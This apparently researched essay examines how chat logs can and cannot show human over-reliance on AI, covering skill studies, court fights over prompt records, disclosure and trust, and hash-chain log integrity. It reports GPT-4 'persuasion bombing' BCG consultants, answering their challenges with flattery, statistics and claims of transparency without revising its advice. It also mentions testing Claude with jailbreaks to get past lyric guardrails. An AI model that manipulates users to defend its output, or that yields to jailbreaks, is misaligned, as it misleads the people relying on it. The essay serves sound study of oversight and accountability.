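Business advice often can't be checked against a correct answer, and a log can make a user look more careful than the result justifies. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. According to Walsh's account from MIT's business school, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. Many consultants tried to check the model's suggestions by asking it to clarify or justify them. Its replies first gave many statistics in support of the original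 recommendation. When consultants pressed further, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency but did not change the conclusion. After more questions, they used a wider mix of arguments and claims to credibility. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

Walsh reports 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244. Both may be right, since Walsh describes the 72 as people who tried to validate the model's output, and they could be part of a larger group.

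Suppose one consultant challenges an AI's recommendation four times before adopting it, and a colleague adopts the same recommendation at once. The first consultant's log is longer and appears to show more checking, but both accepted the same advice. Counting challenges would therefore make the first consultant look less reliant on the AI than the outcome suggests. Measuring reliance also requires the model's replies, because the prompts alone would show that the consultant stopped objecting but not which reply came just before.

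Whether either consultant over-relied depends on whether the advice was wrong. Downes, who writes about education technology, doubts that the task had a correct answer. In an earlier experiment at BCG, several of the same researchers marked recommendations on a business case against a set answer, so this kind of case can have one, though it depends much more on expert judgment than the solution to an equation does. Downes also objects that the researchers studied a model from 2023. The objection is fair, and the results are better evidence about how GPT-4 responded to criticism than about how current models do.

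### Relying on correct answers

An over-reliance rate counts only wrong outputs, so it can miss people who depend heavily on an AI that is usually right. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this kind of dependence in 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers, who were learning Trio, a Python library. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on the 2024 model GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

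The programmers who had used AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 4.15 points lower on average out of 27, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught people how the library worked.

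If a programmer pasted in only correct code from the AI, their over-reliance rate is undefined, because there were no wrong outputs to divide by, and their under-reliance rate is zero. Yet they may have skipped the practice needed to spot the AI's next mistake. Shen and Tamkin did not test whether these programmers later accepted more wrong code, but the quiz results give some reason to expect it.

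To see how people had used the assistant, they watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How the programmer used AI | Programmers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then left all the coding to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
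| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The number of prompts would be a poor guide to these scores. The programmers who had the AI fix and check their code sent 5 to 15 prompts each and learned the least, although a reviewer could easily mistake their logs for evidence of careful work. Whether people pasted the AI's code or typed it by hand did not notably affect their scores.

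The content of the prompts is more informative. According to Shen and Tamkin, the two programmers who averaged 86 percent worked almost the same way as the four who only pasted in code, except that they asked follow-up questions. A complete log would include those questions, but it would not show whether a programmer who pasted in code without asking about it had studied it or just moved on.

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with, and might have done well on the quiz anyway. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review from May 2026, raises the same concern about self-selection in several similar experiments. A fairer test would randomly assign people to ask for either explanations or finished code.

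*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes newer trials with conflicting results on whether AI helps or harms learning. In one trial with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both cases, the effects varied with how people used the AI. In the first trial, the gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In the other trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. A reviewer would therefore learn more by sorting prompts by type than by counting them, although the type of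 prompt may partly reflect the kind of person who wrote it.

People may also hand in work they barely remember. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested whether 55 participants could recall a line of code from their own submission right after a programming session. Of those who had worked without AI, 85 percent recalled one accurately, compared with 48 percent of those who had used it. In a later test, 41 percent of the AI users could not recall any line, compared with 4 percent of the others. A log would show that the AI users had received the code, and perhaps that they had submitted it, but not how much of it they remembered.

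Performance with AI can also be a misleading guide to performance without it. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people could ask for AI help in the second of three phases but not in the third. Those who had asked solved 3.42 items a minute in the third phase, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Their second-phase results, with AI, systematically overestimated how well they would do alone. Here too, people chose whether to ask.

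Even years of records can be ambiguous. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't enforce restrictions on AI, so two users could submit equally good code while one was using AI to learn and the other to avoid practising. One pattern in the practice records was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who appeared on the rosters of two elite programming competitions. So the same pattern could be a warning sign for one user and not for another. The researchers looked to contests that prohibit AI to help distinguish such users.

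### Having a language model score the log

Sorting prompts by hand takes time, and in several of these studies researchers read logs or watched recordings one at a time. LLMography, Bousmah's method for documenting AI conversations, is partly a way to automate this work. A language model scores each conversation on qualities such as traceability, the clarity of the prompts and "human direction", meaning how far the person controlled the process. It also rates the person's dependence on AI and labels the conversation on a scale from "minimal AI assistance" to "AI-dominant production".

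The 19 engineering students' reports in Bousmah's trial averaged 86.8 for human direction and 81.9 for prompt quality. The model rated dependence on AI as moderate in 15 of them and high in two, and labelled none of the conversations AI-dominant. Bousmah takes the scores as a sign that students generally directed the AI rather than using it passively. But the students had volunteered their conversations, and nobody compared the model's scores with independent human ratings, as Bousmah acknowledges. A teacher might have scored the same conversations quite differently.

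Some of the scores for human direction are odd. Three single-turn conversations scored 95, 100 and 95, all well above the average, while a student who spent 57 turns restructuring a document scored only 80. A single request can be clear and detailed, but a one-turn conversation contains no sign that the student questioned or corrected the answer. The model seems to have given more weight to clear instructions than to scrutiny of the results. Someone worried about over-reliance would most want to measure that scrutiny.

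The conversation that scored 100 for human direction scored 10 for auditability and 0 for traceability, which means a reader could not connect it to a finished piece of work. LLMography has a label for insufficient traceability, but the model labelled this conversation "minimal AI assistance". Bousmah also applied the method to the ChatGPT conversation behind the paper itself, and that conversation scored 94 for human direction. This isn't an independent test either, because the author was judging the method using their own work.

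As a simple check, two or more teachers could score the same conversations without seeing the model's scores. Bousmah plans a comparison of this kind. If the teachers agreed with one another but not with the model, its scores would need correcting. If they disagreed among themselves, "human direction" might be too vague to score.

Even accurate scores of this kind would not be reliance rates, because the model doesn't mark each answer right or wrong and record whether the student accepted it. Another language model could do the marking, and the BCG study's researchers recommend such "judge agents" for criticising AI output. But the mistakes most likely to get past a judge may be the plausible ones that also get past people. Suppose a judge wrongly approves five of the 14 errors that the first police officer accepted. It then counts 15 wrong suggestions instead of 20, and the officer accepted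 nine of those 15. The measured over-reliance rate falls from 70 to 60 percent because the judge made some of the same mistakes as the officer. People would need to check a sample of the judge's verdicts, including some of the outputs it approved.

### What happens outside the conversation

A chat log usually begins when the user presses send. Screen recordings in Shen and Tamkin's study show programmers rereading the instructions and rewriting their questions before sending them, and a few spent up to six minutes on a single question. A log would contain only the final wording, which might look as if it had been written quickly.

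People also use AI that the log doesn't cover. In the first of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 percent did so despite stricter warnings. The researchers found out because the coding platform recorded people copying the instructions and pasting in code. A log from the study's own assistant would have been empty for these participants, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that they hadn't used AI. For the main study, the researchers recruited people through a different platform that let them record screens.

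Checking can disappear from the record in the same way. Walsh repeats the BCG researchers' advice to verify facts outside the chat, where the model can't respond with counterarguments. A consultant who follows this advice and looks up the sales figures in a company report leaves no sign of checking in the log, while one who keeps asking the chatbot whether it is sure leaves many. A manager who used logs to reward careful staff could therefore favour the less reliable method. The logic-puzzle experiment measured off-screen time, the part of each problem when a person wasn't active on the screen, but this measure can't distinguish working on paper from taking a break.

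An answer that the user ignores also leaves little trace. If the housing analyst in the earlier example had noticed that the 7.4 percent in the chatbot's draft was wrong and corrected it by hand, the transcript would be the same as if the analyst had missed the mistake. A reviewer would need the finished memo to tell the two cases apart. Without it, the reviewer might count a wrong output as accepted when the analyst had caught it, which would make the measured over-reliance rate too high.

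The classroom trial by Taufer and colleagues shows how much students' work can add to a log of their AI requests. The system recorded the state of a student's code with every request, and the researchers also had the notebooks of code that students submitted. The number of requests was only weakly correlated with how much of a student's code ran successfully (0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one).

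Having the code alongside the requests let the researchers sort 775 requests by purpose. On the first assignment, students mostly wanted to know what to do next, while on the last they mostly needed help with errors and concepts. Students asked the assistant to check something in only 38 requests, about 5 percent. They may have checked their work more often than that, because programmers can also test code by running it.

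The researchers also used the notebooks to interpret cases of little or no use, where a case is one student on one assignment. Based on how much of the code ran without an error message, they classed 23 cases as self-sufficient and 17 as disengaged and struggling. In another 26 cases, students used the assistant on assignments for which they weren't supposed to have it. This use appeared in the log only because they used the course's own assistant rather than an outside one.

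However, code can run without an error and still give the wrong result. This measure would count a student who accepted such code as successful, although accepting a faulty answer is over-reliance. Recording both sides of the exchange gives a reviewer a much better idea of what the student was doing, but someone still has to decide whether the answer was right.

Researchers could solve all these problems and still not know whether anyone takes responsibility for the result. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026), a position paper from September, uses peer review as an example. One reviewer takes a criticism from an AI, checks it against the submission, agrees with it and can defend it. Another pastes in the same criticism but can't explain it. If the criticism is correct, the formulas give both reviewers the same good score, because both accepted a correct output. Ye calls the second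 reviewer's criticism an "unowned judgment", because nobody can answer for it if it causes harm. A record of the conversation can show where the criticism came from, but not whether the reviewer has taken responsibility for it.

Ye also expects some people to avoid the log by using private tools. In a study the paper cites, journalists in Chinese newsrooms often hid their AI use from colleagues because it could make them look lazy or careless. An employer who measured reliance from the remaining logs would be studying people who had the least to hide or hadn't thought to hide their AI use.

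Ye suggests that institutions choose the most important judgments, rather than record everything, and require a named person to explain each one, endorse it, respond to challenges and correct it if necessary. In peer review, these would include the paper's main weaknesses and the final recommendation. Ye offers this as a direction for discussion and hasn't tested it, though the teachers in Maryland who questioned students face to face about their code did something similar. Such questioning takes time, and someone can defend a judgment they only came to understand while preparing for the questions. But it would quickly expose a reviewer who had pasted in a criticism without understanding it, even if the log showed no problem.

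## Selected, deleted and invented logs

A peer reviewer who pastes in an AI's criticism without understanding it may still hand over an accurate log. Other people mislead with a log without forging anything, because genuine messages can give a false impression when others are missing. Of the five main ways to mislead someone reviewing a log, only the last makes the log inauthentic.

| What the person does | Authentic? | Complete? | What could expose it |
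|---|---|---|---|
| Shows only the successful attempts | Yes | No | A count of all attempts, or the provider-side log |
| Deletes the rest | Yes, if anything is left | No | The provider's copy while it lasts, account e-mails, messages that repeat the chat |
| Works in a second account | Yes | No | Passages in the finished work with no source in the log |
| Stages a tidy conversation afterwards | Yes | No | Times later than the drafts |
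| Alters or invents a transcript | No | Often not | Comparison with the provider-side log |

### Showing only the attempts that worked

Concord and other music publishers are suing Anthropic for copyright infringement over song lyrics. Before and after filing suit, the publishers had people prompt Claude to see whether it would produce the lyrics. They gave Anthropic about 4,659 records of prompts and outputs, which they said were all the ones they had relied on in court. Anthropic asked for the rest, which presumably included the failures. It argued that the successes proved little if they had taken "hundreds of unsuccessful attempts".

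Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the Northern District of California refused that request in a May 2025 order in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*. Following *Tremblay*, she treated even the failed prompts as opinion work product because they reveal the lawyers' thinking. A party can lose this protection by using the material in court, because it would be unfair to use a privilege "as both a shield and a sword". The publishers had lost it for the records they cited. But they had cited those records only as examples of infringement, and they had not yet explained how they would prove that Claude readily produced lyrics. The judge thought ordering them to produce every prompt would go further than fairness required, and she left Anthropic free to make narrower requests later.

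By early November, according to the copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), she had ordered the publishers to provide a partial count: how many prompts in a set of 15,000 exchanges came from them or their agents, how many of those had produced lyrics, and how many had failed.

The publishers then revealed that they would call their investigator and some of their own staff to testify that they had used prompts "anyone could do" to obtain lyrics even after Anthropic added guardrails, which are safeguards against such outputs. Van Keulen decided on 18 December that this testimony put the investigation itself at issue, according to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026). Anthropic had to be able to ask how the successful prompts differed from the failures, and whether the witnesses had used jailbreaks, which are prompts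 designed to get around guardrails.

She therefore ordered the publishers to produce every prompt and output from the witnesses' work after the suit began, "negative as well as positive" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Split decision*, 2025). This included prompts that lawyers had written for the witnesses to use. Prompts that the lawyers wrote but no testifying witness used stayed protected, as the trial lawyers Cox and Dabdoub point out in *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking,'* (2026). They advise companies not to build a case on AI tests unless they can defend the tests' completeness.

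Van Keulen required the publishers to provide only statistics on the tests from before the suit, because they planned to use those tests mainly to show that lyrics were easy to get and that Anthropic had infringed wilfully. She reasoned that if the publishers were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic was "entitled to discover the ...". The publishers had to count the successes, the disputed results (such as lyrics that Claude may have made up), the requests stopped by a guardrail, and the other harmless outputs.

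A simple calculation shows why the denominator matters. Suppose each attempt has a 5 percent chance of producing a striking result by luck, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all 40 attempts fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 13 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87

or about 87 percent. Even 14 attempts give a slightly better than even chance. On average, 40 attempts produce two successes. A reviewer who sees only those two has no way to estimate the success rate, while one who knows about all 40 would put it at roughly 5 percent.

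Researchers could mislead a journal in the same way. Someone might have an AI assistant try 40 analyses of the same data and submit only the conversation that produced a statistically significant result. At the usual threshold, each analysis has a 5 percent chance of a false positive when there is no real effect. If the 40 analyses were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 87 percent. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the actual chance would probably be lower, but still much higher than the 5 percent a reader would assume. A journal that asks only for the conversations behind the manuscript may never see the other 39 analyses, and the author may honestly think they don't count.

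The calculation assumes that people don't learn from failure. An investigator who rewrites each failed prompt may have a much better chance on the fortieth attempt than on the first. The count would then measure the investigator's persistence, and judging whether an ordinary user would have written the successful prompt would require reading the prompts themselves. Van Keulen therefore had good reason to demand the full record where the publishers' witnesses would testify that anyone could do it.

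A random sample of ordinary use avoids the selection problem. In May, van Keulen had also ordered Anthropic to give the publishers 5 million exchanges, chosen at random from two periods in 2023 and 2024. The two sides had agreed to assume that about 6 exchanges in 100,000 would be relevant, so the sample should contain about 300 relevant exchanges. For something this rare, the usual formula for the sample size is 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *e*²), where *p* is the expected share and *e* is the margin of error as a fraction of that share. With *p* at 0.00006 and *e* at 0.113, the figure the judge chose, this gives about 5 million. But picking striking examples out of the sample would bring the selection problem back, and in December van Keulen made the publishers supply counts for the sample too.

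### Deleting the log

On 21 May 2026, in *Miller v. Regions Bank*, Judge Harold Mooty of the Northern District of Alabama punished a lawyer for destroying a log the court had ordered him to produce. The lawyer, H. Gregory Harp, who practised alone, had filed a brief in November 2025 with four quotations that did not appear in the cases he cited. Mooty ordered him to explain.

Harp replied that he had used a legal database for research and Microsoft's Copilot to check his grammar and spelling. He didn't mention ChatGPT. At a hearing on 20 April 2026, he admitted using it for "a general search" but insisted that no AI had written a word of the brief. He then conceded that the quotations "could have been generated by ChatGPT". He said he hadn't checked his chat history but was happy to "try to pull a log". The same day, Mooty ordered him to submit screenshots of every ChatGPT conversation about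 the case.

On 29 April, the deadline, Harp submitted an unsigned page stating that his account "has been deleted" and that he had tried in good faith to recover it. Mooty then demanded a sworn explanation and every message Harp had received from OpenAI. The e-mails showed that Harp had bought a ChatGPT Plus subscription four days before filing the brief, although he had told the court he used the free version. They also showed that he had cancelled it on the morning of 23 April, three days after the order. He could have kept his access until 30 April, the day after the deadline, but he requested a $5.27 refund for the last week, which ended it at once.

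Harp admitted deleting the account and said he did so because he was upset at having used ChatGPT at all. Mooty found that he had acted in bad faith and drew the adverse inference that the missing chats would have shown that ChatGPT generated the quotations. (The Delaware judge in the *Subnautica* case had drawn no such inference from the Krafton chief executive's deleted chats.) Mooty imposed only a public reprimand for the false quotations, but for the cover-up he also removed Harp from the case, suspended him from practising in that court for six months and referred him to the state bar.

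An adverse inference is a crude substitute for a log. It settles the dispute, but the court still doesn't know whether Harp asked ChatGPT for quotations, or whether ChatGPT warned him to check them. It also depends on a forum with the power to punish, and no editor or teacher could have ordered Harp to hand over his e-mails from OpenAI. Even in court, Mooty was unsure whether the federal rule on lost electronic evidence covers someone who deprives the court of evidence, because the rule refers to depriving "another party". He therefore also relied on the court's inherent authority.

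Those e-mails exposed the deletion even though they contained none of the conversation. Harp reported the loss six days after he cancelled. OpenAI may still have had copies then, given its 30-day deletion window. Mooty's order doesn't mention any attempt to get them.

### Working in a second account

Harp's first reply is also an example of partial disclosure, since he named the tool that had checked his grammar but left out the one that mattered. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) reports that teachers at a workshop on computing courses described similar behaviour among students. Some students disclose only low-risk uses or leave some uses out. Others declare that they used no AI to avoid writing down the details, and some no longer recognise certain tools as AI, so an incomplete log isn't always an attempt to deceive.

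When someone works in a second account, the log from the first can still be authentic and complete for that account. A reviewer could compare it with the provider's copy and find no discrepancy, because the missing conversation is in the second account. The university or employer that manages the first account cannot see that conversation either.

The evidence has to come from outside the log. If a student's log contains three questions about grammar but the essay includes four polished pages that are in none of the student's drafts, a teacher has reason to ask where those pages came from. An institution can also set traps. Ye describes how ICML, a machine learning conference, used hidden prompts in 2026 to identify reviewers who seemed to have broken a ban on AI, then rejected hundreds of submissions in connection with their reviews. Such a trap can show that someone probably used AI, but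 not what they asked or how much of the judgment they handed over.

### Staging a conversation afterwards

Someone who deleted the original chat, or worked in a private account, may be asked for a log they can't or won't produce. They might create one afterwards by holding a short, sensible conversation with the approved chatbot about work they have already finished. The transcript is authentic, and the provider's copy will match it, because the conversation really took place. But it is incomplete because it leaves out the exchange that shaped the work.

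A staged conversation has a real link, so a working link wouldn't expose it. Bhandari's argument that a convincing fake with a working link is hard to make applies only to invented conversations. Timestamps are more useful, because a conversation that began after the last saved draft can't have produced that draft. To check this, the reviewer needs a transcript with timestamps and a version history. A suspiciously smooth conversation is much weaker evidence of staging, because some people do get what they need on the first try.

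Some logs made after the fact are honest. The cover sheet in *Dangerous Questions in Astronomy Education*, for example, requires them from students who did the assignment without AI. Students also report on the sheet how many hours they spent with AI while working, so a teacher can tell these logs from ones made during the work. Without the sheet, a reader could easily mistake the transcript for a record of how the student did the assignment.

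Asking students for more evidence of their process may not help much. One proposal at the computing workshop was for students to submit their work, their AI logs and a video reflection. The facilitator who reported it had already tried videos and found students using AI to script them. Nobody at the workshop could name any process evidence that AI couldn't generate. In one discussion group, every teacher who collected such evidence said they didn't grade it.

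### Altering or inventing a transcript

A small change to a transcript can shift blame from the user to the chatbot. Suppose the housing analyst had mistyped the vacancy rate as 7.4 percent in the prompt and later changed it to 4.7 in the exported copy. The chatbot would then appear to have introduced the error. The exported log would still contain every message, so it would be complete but not authentic. An invented transcript that replaces a real one is neither complete nor authentic. The provider's log would reveal either falsification, but few reviewers outside a court or a large employer can get it.

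There seem to be no well-documented cases of someone submitting an invented chatbot transcript, and no study appears to have measured how often people alter real ones. This is only weak evidence that either is rare, since a reviewer who sees a single copy has nothing to compare it with. People may also prefer leaving out a conversation to inventing one, because they then don't have to write plausible answers that fit the finished work.

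Submitting chat logs as images offers little protection against falsification. *Generative AI for Learning and Research*, from the Hang Seng University of Hong Kong library, advises students to submit their chat history as images rather than text "to avoid falsification or fabrication". An image takes slightly more effort to change than a text file, but ordinary software can edit either. The university's own chatbot lets students download a conversation in both formats, so they have the image before they submit it. Screenshots also don't ensure a complete record, because the student chooses what to capture, and images are harder to search than text. Mooty asked for screenshots too, but he could order Harp to produce other records and punish Harp for lying about them.

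In *Stay traceable*, the publisher Frontiers gives researchers prompts to paste into a chatbot at the end of a session. Researchers can use one to request a dated log entry, a draft disclosure statement based strictly on that entry, and a checklist of things to verify. They can use another to request an audit record of the tasks, outputs, data and sources, and a third to request the final prompts word for word.

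The model generates these entries instead of copying them from a stored record, so it can misquote a prompt or invent a date. Frontiers warns that models progressively "forget" earlier instructions in long conversations, and it advises users to restate them about every 15 messages. A model that no longer follows an instruction can't be relied on to log it. The template's request for final prompts also leaves out earlier attempts, which is the same selection problem as in *Concord*. A researcher who follows the template in good faith could therefore end up with a record that is neither authentic nor complete.

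The template is still useful as an index to a full transcript. Frontiers separately advises researchers to keep auditable records of their prompts, the model version and the dates, and a reader could check the model's entry against those records. Whoever keeps the transcript would need something stronger, such as digital signatures or hash chains, to show that nobody has changed it.

### What disclosure costs

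People have reasons to hide their AI use even when they have broken no rule. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) is the University of Arizona's summary of 13 experiments that its researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, participants trusted people or firms that disclosed using AI less than those that didn't. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor had graded with AI. Investors' trust in a firm fell 18 percent when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell 20 percent.

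The education researcher Glessmer (2025) reports that students in the grading experiment had less trust in a professor who disclosed using AI than in one who named a human teaching assistant or one who said nothing. The comparison with saying nothing is the most relevant here, because that is the usual alternative to disclosing. Trust still fell when the disclosure specified that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output.

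*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, found that disclosing AI use made people's work seem less typical, less committed and less authentic, and that these impressions helped explain the loss of trust. They point out that people who comply with a disclosure rule are trusted less even when their work is just as good, which gives everyone a reason to conceal their AI use.

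*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with news readers, found that detailed accounts of how a journalist had used AI reduced trust, but one-line notices did not. About two-thirds of the participants still preferred the detailed version. If the result carries over to other work, someone who hands over an entire log could lose more trust than someone who adds a one-sentence disclosure, even if the reviewer asked for the log and finds it more useful.

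Schilke told Ober that trust falls furthest when someone else exposes the AI use. Suppose disclosure reduces trust in a person by *d* and exposure reduces it by a larger amount, *e*. Hiding then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below *d* / *e*, so a person who cares only about trust will hide their AI use. If exposure loses twice as much trust as disclosure, that threshold is one in two. Ober gives no figure for the extra loss from exposure, so that ratio is only an illustration. But a reviewer who has no second copy of the log probably can't bring the chance of exposure anywhere near one in two.

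### Workers whose reliance is visible

Trust ratings don't measure what people do when someone is watching. To study this behaviour, Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "oven". The workers chose an answer, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it if it differed. They knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time. Each earned $10, and a human resources (HR) specialist could recommend inviting them back at double the pay.

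The specialist would see every worker's final accuracy and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds of them, how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see and that the specialist's instructions were to judge who would be most accurate at the same AI-assisted task.

| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
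| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% accuracy | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers got no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Visibility made under-reliance worse. Almog found that the loss of accuracy was about the same as if 14 percent of the switches by workers with hidden reliance had been cancelled at random.

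Almog explains the result with a cutoff. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer when their confidence in their own answer, *p*, is at most the AI's chance of being right, κ. If the worker expects the evaluator to penalise reliance on the AI, the cutoff drops to κ − λ, where λ is the penalty measured in units of accuracy.

The workers' fears were reasonable, judging by how they rated one another. Almog later had 93 of them rate 20 profiles of other workers and paid them according to how accurately one of those workers performed in a second session. Each percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, and each percentage point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three extra switches therefore lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. With κ at 0.85 and λ at 0.36, the cutoff falls to 0.49, so a worker who was 60 percent sure would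 keep their own answer even though the AI was more likely to be right. Some raters may have marked down reliance because they thought a worker who reached 80 percent with little help had more skill of their own, rather than because they disliked AI.

Half of the workers whose reliance on AI was visible had also learned that the specialist knew about their strong track record. This made no difference to their reliance or accuracy. Some said in a questionnaire that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using AI less.

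### Whether compulsory logs change AI use

The workers in Almog's study couldn't hide their reliance on AI, because the only AI available to them recorded it, so making the record visible changed their use of AI for the worse. Most employees and students, however, can open another chatbot on their phones. A compulsory log could lead them to use AI less, or to use it just as much somewhere else, and a manager couldn't tell which from the log alone. Some King's College business students skipped a mandatory declaration, which suggests that requiring a record isn't enough to ensure that people provide it.

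In the design-course workshops described in *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), students disagreed about whether logs would work. Almost all considered submitting chat logs tedious, and one called it "a big ask". Some worried about losing marks for admitting to a minor edit, or about how the log would look to a teacher. One argued that even partial logs would make dishonesty harder and give graders a better idea of how much AI someone had used. That student has a point, because anyone who submits a partial log has to keep the rest of their account consistent with it, but students who chose their excerpts carefully would also benefit.

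Ye proposes to reduce hiding by making disclosure safer. Institutions would agree on which uses of AI are acceptable, let people report them without immediate punishment, and give them a way to correct work that goes wrong. In the trust calculation, this lowers *d*, what a person loses by disclosing, so people have less motive to hide even if the chance of exposure stays the same. Schilke and Reimann likewise recommend workplaces where people regard AI use as normal and legitimate. Ye argues for the proposal but does not test it, and Almog's results suggest that reassurance would not be enough, since workers marked one another down for relying on AI even when only accuracy affected their pay.

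A safe channel must also allow some of what the log shows to have consequences, or the reviewer can't hold anyone to account. Those consequences could depend on errors and lies rather than on AI use itself. Mooty did roughly this in Alabama. He wrote that he was not punishing Harp merely for using AI, and that lawyers would have "no incentive to be candid" unless covering up a mistake was punished more severely than making one. Two months earlier, in *State National Insurance v. Treadwell*, a lawyer had admitted to misusing AI and apologised. Mooty did not fine or suspend him, remove him from the case or refer him to the state bar.

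## Showing that a log is intact and complete

Judge Mooty could punish a lawyer for destroying a log, but most reviewers lack that power and see only the copy someone gives them. Cryptography can help them check whether anyone has changed that copy. It helps much less with finding exchanges that were never logged. Reviewers usually need a record that someone else kept to find those.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

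A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character of the file gives a hash that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a hash can be used to identify a file. A teacher who writes down the hash of a transcript on Monday can tell on Friday whether the file has changed, without keeping a second copy.

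A log grows one entry at a time, so many logging systems link the hashes into a chain:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. Each hash therefore depends on its own entry and every entry before it.

Suppose the housing analyst had used an agent to write the memo, and the session log has five entries. Someone later changes the 4.7 in entry 3 to 7.4, so that the agent appears to have copied the mistake from the report.

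| Entry | What it records | Its hash | After the change to entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The analyst asks for a memo | h_1 | Same |
| 2 | The agent opens the report | h_2 | Same |
| 3 | The report gives the vacancy rate as 4.7 percent | h_3 | Different |
| 4 | The agent writes 7.4 percent in the memo | h_4 | Different, because it depends on h_3 |
| 5 | The agent tells the analyst the memo is ready | h_5 | Different, because it depends on h_4 |

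Anyone who kept the old h_5 can recompute the chain and see that the result no longer matches. Someone who kept all five hashes could also see that the first mismatch is at entry 3.

Unless a verifier has an old hash to compare, the chain offers little protection against whoever controls the whole log. That person can change entry 3, recompute h_3, h_4 and h_5, and hand over a chain with no visible fault. They can also delete entries from the end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes security software for AI agents that design genomes, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A five-entry log without its last entry looks like a four-entry log. The software therefore lets a verifier check a log against a final hash and an entry count stored elsewhere.

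In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a hash chain by editing or deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed the change at nine positions but not at the final entry, because their design stores each entry's hash in the next entry, and no entry follows the final one. It also failed to expose forks, in which the keeper of a log shows different people different versions. Each version is internally consistent, so someone has to compare them to find the fork. The researchers caught every fork by publishing hashes of the log at regular intervals and checking each version against them.

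### Signatures, timestamps and Merkle trees

A hash doesn't show who produced a log or when. For that, logging systems add other techniques.

A signer computes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A signed h_5 shows that the holder of the private key vouched for those five entries, but not that the entries are true. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing the requests and outputs of language models, notes that a signature can show that a trusted issuer linked an output to a request, but the answer may still be wrong. If the person under review holds the key, they can also sign a rewritten log, although the signature would link them to it.

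A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service, which receives a hash of the record, adds the time and signs both. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a timestamped hash can show that a record existed in a particular form by a given time. It doesn't show how long before then the record was created. If a teacher required a timestamped log with every draft of an essay, a student who staged a conversation after finishing the essay would have no timestamps from the days the drafts were written.

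A Merkle tree lets a reviewer check one entry without seeing the others. The software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, called the root, remains. In a log of eight entries, a reviewer who has the root and entry 3 needs three more hashes to confirm that entry 3 is in the log: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. For 10,000 entries, the reviewer needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. A similar proof can show that today's log still begins with everything in last week's.

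| Technique | Question it answers | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Has anyone changed the log since someone else received its last hash? | A complete rewrite, if nobody else has an old hash |
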